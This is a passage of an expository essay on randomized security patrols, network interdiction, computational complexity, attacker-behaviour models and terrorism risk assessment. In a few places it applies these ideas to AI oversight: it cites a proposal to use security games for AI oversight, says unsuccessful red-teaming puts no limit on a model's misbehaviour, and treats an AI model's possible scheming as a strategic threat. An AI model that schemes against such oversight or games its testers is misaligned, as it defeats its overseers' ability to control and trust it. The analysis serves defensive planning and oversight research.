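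The Coast Guard has used the PROTECT system in the port of Boston since April 2011. It randomly chooses when each patrol starts, which areas the boat visits and what the crew does there. An and colleagues compared patrols before and after its introduction. Before, patrols were sparse on one day of the week and peaked on another, and crews didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets most often. Both problems disappeared after PROTECT was introduced. A Coast Guard team that played the attacker also judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard exceeded its required number of visits without adding boat hours or crews.

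This evidence is better than that from Los Angeles because it includes a comparison with the old schedule. However, crews received improved guidance at the same time, so the randomised schedule may not explain all of the improvement. The mock attackers belonged to the Coast Guard, and Coast Guard staff wrote the paper with the system's designers.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using such games for AI oversight and write that the games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite two benefit-cost studies from 2020, but Milind Tambe, a co-author of the proposal, helped to design all three systems.

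Better evidence would be hard to collect. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues point out in *Security Applications* that security agencies can't publish much of their data, that it may be unethical to give some places worse protection for an experiment, and that nobody can control how many attacks criminals plan. The evidence so far supports the claim that these systems made schedules less predictable and matched them better to the value of the targets, but it is unknown whether they prevented any attacks.

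### The unguarded day

Randomising lowers the average loss but allows a larger loss from a single attack. Under the 60–40 schedule, the more valuable target has no guard on 40% of days, and an attacker who strikes it on one of those days does 3 of damage. With a fixed guard, the loss never exceeds 2. A customs service facing thousands of small smuggling attempts can judge a schedule by its average loss. A low average is much less reassuring if the more valuable target is a chemical plant next to a city.

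One response is to give such a target a higher value. If the first target's loss is raised from 3 to 30, the best schedule guards it about 94% of the time. The expected loss is then 1.88, compared with 2 for a fixed guard. Many planners would refuse to leave the plant unguarded one day in 16 to reduce the average loss by 6%.

The planner can respond more directly by minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected loss, while averaging over only a tiny share of the worst ones comes close to considering the single worst result. The table compares the schedules by CVaR for the original two targets when the attacker picks the target that is worse for the city.

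| Share of worst outcomes counted | 60–40 schedule | Fixed guard at the first target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 40% or less | 3 | 2 |

If the planner counts only the worst 60% of outcomes or fewer, no other odds do better than the fixed guard either, so the objection is correct for a planner at least that cautious.

*The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) shows that the stage at which the planner takes the average also matters. Suppose smugglers have three routes, two tunnels that carry 10 loads each and a bridge that carries 8, and the police can close two of the three. Repairs will reduce one tunnel to 4 loads, but the police don't know which. There is also a 50% chance of snow, which would reduce the bridge to 2.

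If the police close both tunnels, either 8 or 2 loads get through, with equal probability. If they close the bridge and a randomly chosen tunnel, either 10 or 4 get through, again with equal probability. Closing both tunnels is plainly better. But an earlier method averaged over the random choice before measuring risk, which treats the random plan as a certain 7 loads. For a planner who counts only the worse half of outcomes, closing both tunnels scores 8, so the random plan looks better. Measuring risk over the random choice and the other uncertainties together gives 10 for the random plan and 8 for closing both tunnels.

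With this correction, Sadana and Delage found that randomising can still help a risk-averse planner, by hedging against uncertainty about how much each route can carry. The smugglers in their model see the draw, so the benefit doesn't come from surprise. Suppose one of two roads can carry 10 loads and the other none, and the police can close one but don't know which is which. Any fixed choice might let 10 loads through, while a coin toss lets through 5 on average, whichever road carries the loads.

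Randomising seldom helped in their tests. When the planner knew the probabilities of the different capacities, a fixed plan was optimal in all 100 problems. At the highest level of uncertainty, randomising made no difference in 78 problems, improved the result by less than 1% in 14, and improved it by an average of 4.7% in the other eight. In those eight, it also did better on new data, by about 19% on average. But the tests averaged the worst 95% of outcomes, which is only slightly more cautious than averaging all of them, so they give little support for randomising the defence of a target whose loss would be irreversible. It is safer to guard such a target every day and randomise only the remaining guards.

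### Keeping the draw secret and following it

The benefit of surprise depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. If the attacker always knows where the guard is, the 60–40 schedule gives an average loss of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, which is worse than the fixed guard. If the draw leaks on a share s of days, the average loss is 1.2 + 1.2s, so randomising is better than the fixed guard only if s is below two thirds.

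An attacker who can look for checkpoints on every road in the morning and strike in the afternoon can learn that day's draw without a spy. Planners can reduce this risk by drawing late, moving guards during the day or making them hard to recognize. For example, the Air Marshal Service changed its check-in and boarding procedures to protect the anonymity of marshals on duty, according to GAO.

Staff must also follow the randomly drawn schedule. ARMOR lets police officers require or forbid a checkpoint, because they may have information that the software lacks. But in the example with checkpoints A, B and C, forbidding C leaves only one possible plan, A and B, and an attacker who notices can use C. The guarantee would no longer hold if officers made such changes often. ARMOR warns users about some of these changes but doesn't block them, and Pita and colleagues report that the police rarely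 made them.

Missed patrols do similar damage. The best odds often make several targets equally attractive, so weaker coverage at any one of them gives the attacker a better option. If the guard in the two-target example covers the first target 50% of the time instead of 60%, and is off duty for the missing 10%, the expected loss rises from 1.2 to 1.5. An and colleagues found in simulations that when actual coverage differed from the plan, a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker led to larger losses than one designed for an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes.

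Random schedules can also look wrong to the people who use them. During a 60-day test, a Coast Guard user asked whether PROTECT was faulty because it never scheduled a patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, about two hours should go unused by chance. A supervisor who changed the schedule to include every hour would make the schedule easier to predict, since an attacker could work out which hours remained.

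## Allowing for limits on computation

A guard's schedule works as calculated only if the planner can compute the best schedule and the attacker then picks the best target against it. On a large system, the planner's software may fail to find the worst attack. Attackers also make mistakes, but a planner who relies on those mistakes may face an attacker who searches better than the planner does.

### How hard the planner's problem is

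The operator's problem is comparatively easy because it is a linear program. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently, which usually means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient method for the attacker's problem. Its yes-or-no version is whether there is an attack within the budget after which at most t units get through. Given such an attack, anyone can prove that the answer is yes by running the operator model once.

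The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check efficiently. Maximum-flow interdiction is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

The planner has the harder question of whether there is a defence that lets at least t units through for every attack. Naming a defence doesn't prove that the answer is yes, because someone would still have to check that no attack defeats it. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level, and each further level adds another "for every" or "there is". A problem is complete for a level if it is among the hardest problems there. The table gives results that *On the completeness of several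 fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* proves or cites.

| Problem | Question | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-flow interdiction | Is there an attack after which at most t units get through? | NP |
| Knapsack interdiction | Is there an attack such that every packing of the remaining items is worth less than t? | Σ₂ |
| Power-grid hardening | Is there a defence such that every attack leaves the cost at or below t? | Σ₂ |
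| Maximum flow with hardening | Is there a defence such that every attack leaves at least t units? | Σ₂ |
| Three-level critical node problem | Is there a vaccination plan such that, for every infection, there is a quarantine plan that saves at least t nodes? | Σ₃ |

In the critical node problem, a defender vaccinates some nodes of a network, an attacker infects others, and the defender then quarantines nodes to stop the virus from spreading.

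Power-grid hardening also has three moves, but it is only at the second level because the operator's last move is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Knapsack interdiction reaches the same level with two moves because packing is hard even without an attacker. Adding hardening raises knapsack interdiction to the third level, Σ₃. This fits the tests by Leitner and colleagues, in which some small packing problems were harder to solve than huge road networks.

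The proof for knapsack interdiction starts from a logical formula whose variables are split between two players. The first player chooses values for one set of variables and tries to make the formula false whatever values the second player chooses for the rest. Deciding whether the first player can succeed is a known Σ₂-complete problem. The proof turns the formula into items to pack. Each variable has one item for "true" and one for "false", and the attacker sets a variable by removing one of its two items. The weights and values are long numbers in which each digit corresponds to one variable or one part of the formula, so the packer can reach the target value only by making the formula true. An efficient method for solving the packing game would therefore also solve the logical problem.

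The table's results for knapsack interdiction, maximum flow with hardening and critical nodes hold even when every protection and every attack uses the same amount of budget. The ordinary packing problem, by contrast, becomes easy when every item weighs the same.

Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, explain that if Σ₂ is harder than NP, as most researchers believe, no mixed-integer program of reasonable size can describe a Σ₂-complete problem. Planners therefore usually need an iterative algorithm when the defender moves first. Grüne and Wulf prove a single general theorem that places more than 70 problems at the second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

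*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to contests in which the two sides take turns protecting and blocking for any number of rounds. For many classic NP-complete problems, such as packing and the travelling salesman problem, each additional move raises the contest by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, the contest becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

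Interdiction is hard because the attacker makes yes-or-no choices, so solving the operator's linear program faster would not make it easy.

### What an incomplete search proves

When an exact method takes too long, analysts often use a greedy search, which makes the best single cut, then the best second cut given the first, and so on. Unlike a ranked list, the search recalculates the flow after each cut. In the undefended five-pipe network, it first cuts A, which leaves 4 units. The best second cut is B or C, which leaves 2. The analyst would report that 2 units survive the worst two cuts, although cutting D and E stops all the oil.

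Replacing just one of the two pipes the search selected, A and B, does not improve the answer, because every pair that includes either pipe leaves at least 2 units. The only better attack cuts two other pipes.

The greedy search does prove something, namely that two cuts can cost at least 8 of the 10 units. For a given defence w, let L(w, x̂) be the loss from any attack x̂ that a search has found, V(w) the worst-case loss, and U(w) a limit that someone has proved for every attack. Then

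$$L(w, \hat{x}) \le V(w) \le U(w).$$

A longer search can raise the left-hand figure, but only the right-hand one supports a claim that the system is safe.

To find U(w), the analyst needs an argument that covers every attack. One way is to solve a relaxation, an easier version of the attacker's problem with some rules removed, such as the rule against partial cuts. Every real attack is still possible in the easier problem, so its worst loss is at least as large as the worst loss in the real problem.

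Another way is to find an operating plan that works after every attack. If the planner hardens A and D, the operator can always send 5 units through those two pipes, so no attack can cause a loss of more than 5.

The table compares the two kinds of figure for an attacker who can cut two pipes. The proven limits come from the relaxation, with a penalty of 1 for using a cut pipe.

| Hardened pipes | Loss the greedy search finds | Proven limit on the loss | True worst-case loss |
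|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A and D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A planner who looked only at the greedy results would think that hardening A raises the loss from 8 to 10, which is impossible because hardening a pipe never gives the attacker a new option. The greedy search makes a mistake on the undefended network that it doesn't make once A is hardened. The planner would also think that hardening D achieves nothing, although it reduces the true worst-case loss from 10 to 8. Because the size of the search's error varies between defences, its results can't reliably rank them.

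In the last three rows, the two figures match, so the greedy attack is a worst-case attack and the analyst can stop. In the first row, the analyst knows only that the true loss is between 8 and 10.

A proven limit can be far too pessimistic. With the larger penalty of 2, the relaxation did not rule out a single cut stopping all the oil, although 4 units get through. Such a limit may lead a planner to overspend, but it can't make an unsafe system look safe.

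Some search methods have a proven limit on how far their results can fall short of the worst case. If a method always finds an attack that causes at least half of the worst possible loss, and it finds one that causes a loss of 4 units, then no attack can cause a loss of more than 8. Without such a proof, a search that finds no serious attack puts no upper limit on the possible loss, and the same is true when testers fail to make an AI model misbehave.

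Analysts can also skip the search and judge a system by a simpler measure, such as how many connections each junction has. Brown and colleagues argue in their 2006 paper that this leads to sensible defences only if the system is very simple or the attacker plans with the same measure.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers may also fail to find the worst attack. The most common way to model this is quantal response, a choice rule in which the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a worse one. If $G_t$ is the attacker's expected gain at target t under the planner's schedule, the probability of an attack there is

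$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda G_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda G_s}}.$$

λ measures how well the attacker chooses. When λ is 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target. As λ grows, the probabilities approach those of a perfect attacker, who always picks the best target. When λ is 1, a target that offers one more point of expected gain than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The attacker is therefore more likely to make mistakes that lose a little expected gain than mistakes that lose a lot.

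Small mistakes can greatly increase the defender's loss when the two sides value targets differently. In the earlier example with one guard, the city loses 3 and the attacker gains 1 at the first target, while the city loses 2 and the attacker gains 4 at the second. The table compares three schedules, and its last column shows the city's loss if the attacker picks the target that is worse for the city.

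| Chance of guarding the first target | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to an attacker with λ = 1 | Loss at the worse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The first schedule is almost the best against a perfect attacker, but it depends on the attacker noticing that an expected gain of 0.84 at the second target is better than 0.79 at the first. An attacker with λ = 1 chooses the second target only 51% of the time, and the city's expected loss more than triples. The second schedule is the best against this attacker. It does somewhat worse than the first against a perfect attacker, but depends less on the attacker's precision. The third does equally well against every attacker, but the city can't use it to benefit from knowing what the attacker wants.

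### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their partners tested such defences on 218 people, who played the attacker in 2,960 games (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010, *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*). The games used four settings based on security at Los Angeles International Airport, six ways of choosing the defence, and four conditions that varied how much the players could observe.

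The method behind ARMOR, which assumes a perfect attacker, did worse than a new method that allowed for human weaknesses. The new method assumed that players might settle for a nearly optimal target and tended to misjudge, in a predictable way, the odds that a target was guarded. In some cases ARMOR's method did worse even than simple baselines, such as spreading the guards evenly or assuming that the attacker might choose any target.

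*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested quantal response in an online game with eight gates and three guards. Players saw the chance that each gate was guarded, the reward for opening an unguarded gate and the penalty for getting caught. The game used seven sets of rewards and penalties with ten defences for each, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 combinations.

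About two thirds of the players didn't choose the gate that a perfect attacker would have chosen. Defences based on quantal response did better on average than the perfect-attacker defence in all seven sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

The maximin defence, which protects against the choice that is worst for the defender, did significantly worse on average than the quantal defences in all seven sets. But it usually had the best result against the single most damaging player, while the perfect-attacker defence was among the worst on that measure. The three schedules above show the same pattern. A planner who can absorb individual losses would prefer the quantal defence, but fear of a single disaster is a reason to choose maximin.

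One gate helps explain the better average. Players stood to gain 1 point for attacking it successfully and lose 10 if caught, so two of the competing methods assumed attackers would avoid it and almost never guarded it. About a tenth of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points whenever they found it unguarded. Quantal response always assigns some probability to an attack on every target, which is a reason to guard even the unlikely ones.

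Nguyen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the advantage would hold against better attackers in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013). Across their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The players included 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who faced 22 sets of rewards and penalties. The error-based defence beat the perfect-attacker defence in all 22 sets, and significantly in 19, even though its designers had fitted it to the choices of ordinary online workers.

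The experts chose better than the online workers, but both groups were far from perfect. Nguyen and colleagues estimated λ at 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. If one gate was worth one expected point more than another, online workers were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to choose it, and experts about 2.5 times as likely.

The usual formula also described people poorly, fitting players' choices in only 8% of 100 tested sets of rewards and penalties. A revised version, which assumes that players weigh the guard's odds, the reward and the penalty separately instead of calculating an expected gain, fitted 51%. Nguyen and colleagues used the revised formula for their error-based defence.

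A planner can also allow for attackers' mistakes without predicting them. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents a method called MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. MATCH had done better than the ordinary quantal defence in earlier tests. Against online workers, the revised quantal defence was significantly better than MATCH in 13 of the 22 sets and significantly worse in one. Against the experts, it was significantly better in six and worse in three. The detailed model of mistakes therefore had a smaller advantage against people it hadn't been fitted to.

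These experiments are good evidence that people don't choose like perfect attackers when they have to decide quickly. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, players took an average of 28 minutes to play 40 games and earned about two dollars. A group that plans one attack for months has more time and more reason to get it right, and it could use software to compare its options. Attackers may also learn, and *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after successes and failures.

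### Misjudging how well the attacker chooses

A planner who uses quantal response has to estimate λ and may get it wrong. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied the effect of such errors in simulations of a defender who places decoys in a network of computers and physical devices. They paired each of six assumed values of λ with each of six true values, from 0.5 to 50, in four games. The quantal defence did better than the perfect-attacker defence in all 144 cases, but often by very little. In the game they describe in most detail, the defender scored about −77 and the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points.

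Most of the advantage came from ties, which the standard calculation assumes the attacker breaks in the defender's favour. An attacker who follows the quantal rule picks each of the tied targets equally often. If T is the set of tied targets and $D_t$ the defender's score when the attacker strikes target t, the standard calculation overstates the score of this defence against a nearly perfect quantal attacker by

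$$\Delta = \max_{t \in T} D_t - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_t.$$

In the city's example, guarding the first target with probability 0.2 creates a tie. The city then expects to lose 0.4 if the attacker breaks the tie in the city's favor, but 1.4 if the attacker tosses a coin. Raising the probability to 0.21 is enough to make a perfect attacker choose the second target, but λ would have to be about 59 for an attacker to choose it 95% of the time.

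The overstatement was about half a point in the game with the small advantages. In another game, which scored the same kinds of vulnerability by an older standard, it was about 17 points. In that game, the perfect-attacker defence had an expected score of −63 but an actual score of about −80.

Rahman and colleagues also tested one fixed quantal defence against 18 simulated attackers, some of which followed quite different rules. That defence did better than the perfect-attacker defence against 12 of them, about the same against two, and slightly worse against four. Those four attackers always or often struck the single best target, and the loss against them was at most 0.24 points.

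The planner therefore lost little by using the quantal defence in these games, even after misjudging λ. But all the attackers were simulated. The two defences also protected nearly the same devices, so the results don't show how much harm a misjudgement would do if the defences were very different.

Allowing for mistakes can also make it harder to compute a defence. In *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023) applied quantal response to an attacker who chooses a whole path through a network. There may be far too many paths to list, but they found an efficient way to add up the paths' probabilities from one node to the next. A computer can then improve a defence step by step, but it may stop at one that is better than all similar defences but not the best overall. They also proved that the planner's problem is NP-hard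 when the attacker makes no mistakes.

### Attackers who compute better than the defender

Quantal response describes only attackers who fall short of the best choice. A defence fitted to such attackers can fail badly against a better one. Suppose a city has the original two targets, both sides agree that an attack does 3 damage at the first and 2 at the second, and the city infers from its records that attackers choose at random. The city would then do best to guard the first target every day, for an expected loss of 1. But a competent attacker would strike the second target and do 2 damage. The 60–40 schedule would have limited the expected loss to 1.2 against either attacker.

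The planner's own search can also be the weak point, as Brown and colleagues warned. In the five-pipe example, a planner who trusted the greedy search would expect at least 2 units of oil to keep flowing after two cuts, but an attacker who checked all ten pairs of pipes would stop all the oil.

The defender can't rely on interdiction also being hard for the attacker, because many cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy. Hardening a road network against delays is a Σ₂-complete problem, yet Leitner and colleagues solved nearly all of their road problems exactly. The cases used to prove a problem hard can be very different from real ones. In the packing proof, a formula with four variables and three parts produces an item that weighs 100,000,101. Cryptographers make nearly every case hard by choosing random keys, but a planner can't choose the case because the network already exists.

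The attacker also has less to compute than the planner, because the attacker doesn't have to find the worst possible attack or prove anything about the alternatives. Even the greedy search finds an attack that stops 80% of the oil. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about effort, noting that the defender has to protect a huge and dispersed set of targets while the attacker can concentrate on a few.

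In complexity theory, the planner's problem is one level above the attacker's in the polynomial hierarchy, because the planner has to find a defence that works against every attack, while the attacker needs only one attack that works against the chosen defence. If the operator's problem is a linear program, the attacker can check a candidate attack quickly by running the operator model. The planner has no similarly quick way to prove that no successful attack exists, and usually has to finish before the attacker starts.

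A proven limit on the loss covers every attack in the attack set, so it holds however well the attacker computes, as long as the model is right. A planner who expects a more capable opponent should therefore compare defences by their proven limits, and may prefer a defence that is easy to verify to one that only looks better in a search. With pipes A and D hardened, anyone can confirm from their capacities that 5 units will get through. The guarded ten-mile zones around the petroleum storage sites have a similar advantage, because three-quarters of the capacity survives any attack outside them, even by an attacker with unlimited computing power.

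## Choosing between worst-case and average-case analysis

A proven limit on the loss doesn't establish how likely that loss is, so the planner must still decide whether to guard against the worst case or the average case. Risk analysts have debated this choice most fully in relation to terrorism. After September 11, 2001, the US government had to divide its security spending among thousands of targets, with little experience to help it estimate the chance of an attack on any of them.

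### Multiplying three estimates

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk from judged probabilities of attack, of success and of consequence. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for nuclear power plants. For terrorism, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{Risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C.$$

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and C is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose analysts judge that there is a 2% chance that terrorists will attack a port next year, that half of such attacks would succeed, and that a success would cost $500 million. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million a year. A fence that halves the chance of success saves $2.5 million a year, so it is worth buying for $1 million. An attacker-defender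 model could help analysts decide where to put the fence, but not whether it is worth the price, because the worst-case loss doesn't depend on how likely the attack is.

Analysts often break a scenario into steps with an event tree, in which the probability of each branch depends on the branches before it. For a nuclear attack, the steps might be acquiring the material, processing it, building a weapon and using it. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reports that officials find this useful because they may know much more about one step than another, and can direct research to the step where their ignorance matters most.

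The Department of Homeland Security based its national assessment of bioterrorism mainly on probabilistic risk assessment. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council objected that terrorists observe defences and pursue their own objectives. The committee wanted the department to calculate the probability of each attack from a model of the terrorists' decisions. Ezell and colleagues defended the use of intelligence analysts' direct estimates of these probabilities.

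They point out that officials already act on such judgments, but usually receive them in words. A US intelligence estimate in 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers would have exposed the disagreement but not resolved it, and a planner who put those answers into the formula would get risks that differed by a factor of four.

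Ezell and colleagues accept that P(A) is usually the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. They suggest asking experts for comparisons, because an expert who can't put a probability on a nuclear attack may still be able to judge that a "dirty bomb" made from hospital material is more likely. They also accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating the probabilities for the present defences and revising them when the defences change. For example, analysts have judged that equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles. Because nobody can be sure that terrorists have noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues would often show officials the original and revised estimates together.

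But they go further, claiming that basing a probability on present knowledge is fundamentally the same for terrorism as for natural hazards or machines. Gerald Brown, of the Monterey group, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied to this claim.

### Estimates that change the attack

The probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can depend on what people have written about it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He carries out the third, so any ranking the experts produce becomes wrong once he learns it.

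An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an attacker has no idea which attack would work and picks the one the defender's experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts' first choice is then always the attack that happens, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate if the attacker had followed it.

Both examples require the attacker to know the estimates or infer them from where the guards are. A third example works even if the estimates stay secret. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be 20%, 50% or 80%. An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for an 80% day succeeds 80% of the time, after an average of three days. The analysts therefore can't assign P(S | A) a single value until they specify how the attacker decides when to strike.

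Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invented the following record of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. In the top row, type A appears about four times as likely to succeed only because the elite attackers nearly always use it. A defender who saw only that row would spend the money on stopping type A. If the new defences pushed every attacker to type B and these success rates held, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

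The elite attackers used type B only 11 times, which is odd if it was so much easier for them. Opportunities for it may be rare or require a lot of resources, in which case few of them would switch to it if the defender guarded against type A. The defender can't tell from the success rates alone, and so still needs to know how the attackers choose between the two types.

### An attacker who investigates first

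The main example in the paper shows how a planner can misallocate a budget even when everyone agrees on the initial probabilities. An attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and these defences don't make success less likely, so they don't affect his choice.

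A simple risk assessment predicts plan B and recommends guarding against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which still works with probability 0.3. The expected numbers of lives saved are

$$\text{guard against B:} \quad 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000,$$
$$\text{split the defence:} \quad 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

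Splitting the defence is better because it also protects people when the attacker discovers that B won't work. The table extends the comparison to attackers who can learn less or more. In the last row, the attacker can find out whether each plan will work, and uses A if both will.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths, guarding against B | Expected deaths, splitting |
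|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding against B alone is right in the first row, as Brown and Cox acknowledge. It would also be right if research could only refine B's probability to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, because B would still be the better plan in every case. If the planner thinks the attacker can either investigate B or learn nothing useful, splitting the defence saves more lives on average only when there is a more than 62.5% chance that the attacker can investigate B.

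The figure of 576,000 is an average over probabilities. An analyst could have reached it by adding a branch for the attacker's research to a decision tree, which Ezell and colleagues count as a form of probabilistic risk assessment. The example is therefore consistent with using expected losses, but it shows the danger of replacing the attacker's decision with one judged probability. Brown and Cox themselves recommend modelling what the attacker might learn, though whether defenders usually know enough to do this remains in dispute.

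Brown and Cox also conclude that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. An attacker who can investigate both plans has a 28% chance of learning that neither will work, in which case he doesn't attack. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, which they describe as the lowest risk in the example. But every attack he makes succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.72, compared with 0.6 for an attacker who can't investigate. Expected deaths are also higher whichever of the two defences is in place. If the defender has done nothing, the information lowers the total expected harm only when a failed attack does more than 30% as much harm as a successful one. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this example. A defender who can credibly show that an attack would fail may deter it, whereas a machine fault or a storm can't be deterred.

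### Concentrating or spreading protection

The best allocation against a random threat can differ considerably from the best one against a strategic threat. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the two for a planner who divides a limited resource among several sites. The planner should concentrate the resource where it has the most effect if threats are random, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic.

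Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give formulas that explain the difference. Let $b_i$ be the damage at site i without protection, $a_i$ the reduction from each unit spent there, and $x_i$ the number of units. If a random event hits site i with probability $\pi_i$, each unit prevents an expected loss of $\pi_i a_i$. The planner should spend on the site where this product is largest until it is fully protected, then move to the next. Against a strategic attacker, the best plan with one type of resource is

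$$x_i = \frac{\max(0,\ b_i - \theta)}{a_i}, \qquad \text{with θ chosen so that } \textstyle\sum_i x_i \text{ equals the budget.}$$

Here θ is the damage that the attacker can still do. The planner reduces the possible damage to θ at every site where it would be higher, and spends nothing on the other sites.

For example, suppose three sites would suffer damage of 10, 8 and 6 if hit. The planner can allocate nine units of protection among them, and each unit reduces the damage at its site by 1. A storm would hit one of the sites, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

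| Plan | Units at each site | Expected damage from a storm | Damage from a strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against storms | 9, 0, 0 | 4.1 | 8 |
| Best against a strategic attacker | 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 3.75, 3, 2.25 | 5.4 | 6.25 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues note that planners commonly allocate resources proportionally, but that this matches neither of the best plans. In this example, proportional allocation does worse than the strategic plan against both threats.

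With only one type of resource, the planner can also start the strategic plan on a small budget and add to it later, because a larger budget never requires removing protection from a site. This was impossible with the bridges of Königsberg, where the value of protecting one bridge depended on which others were protected. The 2012 paper shows that with two types of resource, a larger budget can require removing protection even when the sites are independent.

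### What each approach costs when it is wrong

The game with one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 2, shows how much a defender loses by choosing the wrong approach. The table compares a fixed guard with the 60–40 schedule, called the mix.

| Type of strike | Always guard the first target | 60–40 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equally likely at either target | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Strategic, knowing the schedule | 2.0 | 1.2 |

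Using the mix when strikes are random costs 0.2 more than necessary. Using the fixed guard when the attacker is strategic costs 0.8 more. If the attacker is strategic with probability p, the fixed guard has an expected loss of

$$1.0\,(1 - p) + 2.0\,p = 1 + p,$$

while the mix always loses 1.2. The mix is therefore better once p exceeds 0.2. No schedule between the two does better than both of them at any value of p, so the planner needs to know only on which side of 0.2 the probability falls. That is much easier than estimating it exactly, whether p is the chance that a saboteur is studying the guard's schedule or the chance that an AI model is scheming.

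More generally, let $r$ be the extra loss from the worst-case plan when the threat is random, and $s$ the extra loss from the average-case plan when the threat is strategic. The worst-case plan is the better of the two when

$$p > \frac{r}{r + s}.$$

For the three sites, $r$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 3, so the threshold is about 0.23. In the five-pipe example with a careless or informed attacker, the same formula gives the threshold of one third.

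These thresholds are low because the random threats in the examples are hard to predict, so planning for them specifically reduces losses only slightly. If random strikes instead hit the first target 90% of the time, always guarding it loses only 0.2 on average, while the mix loses 1.0 more. The threshold then rises to 0.56. A planner with good evidence about ordinary accidents therefore needs stronger evidence of a strategic opponent before changing the plan.

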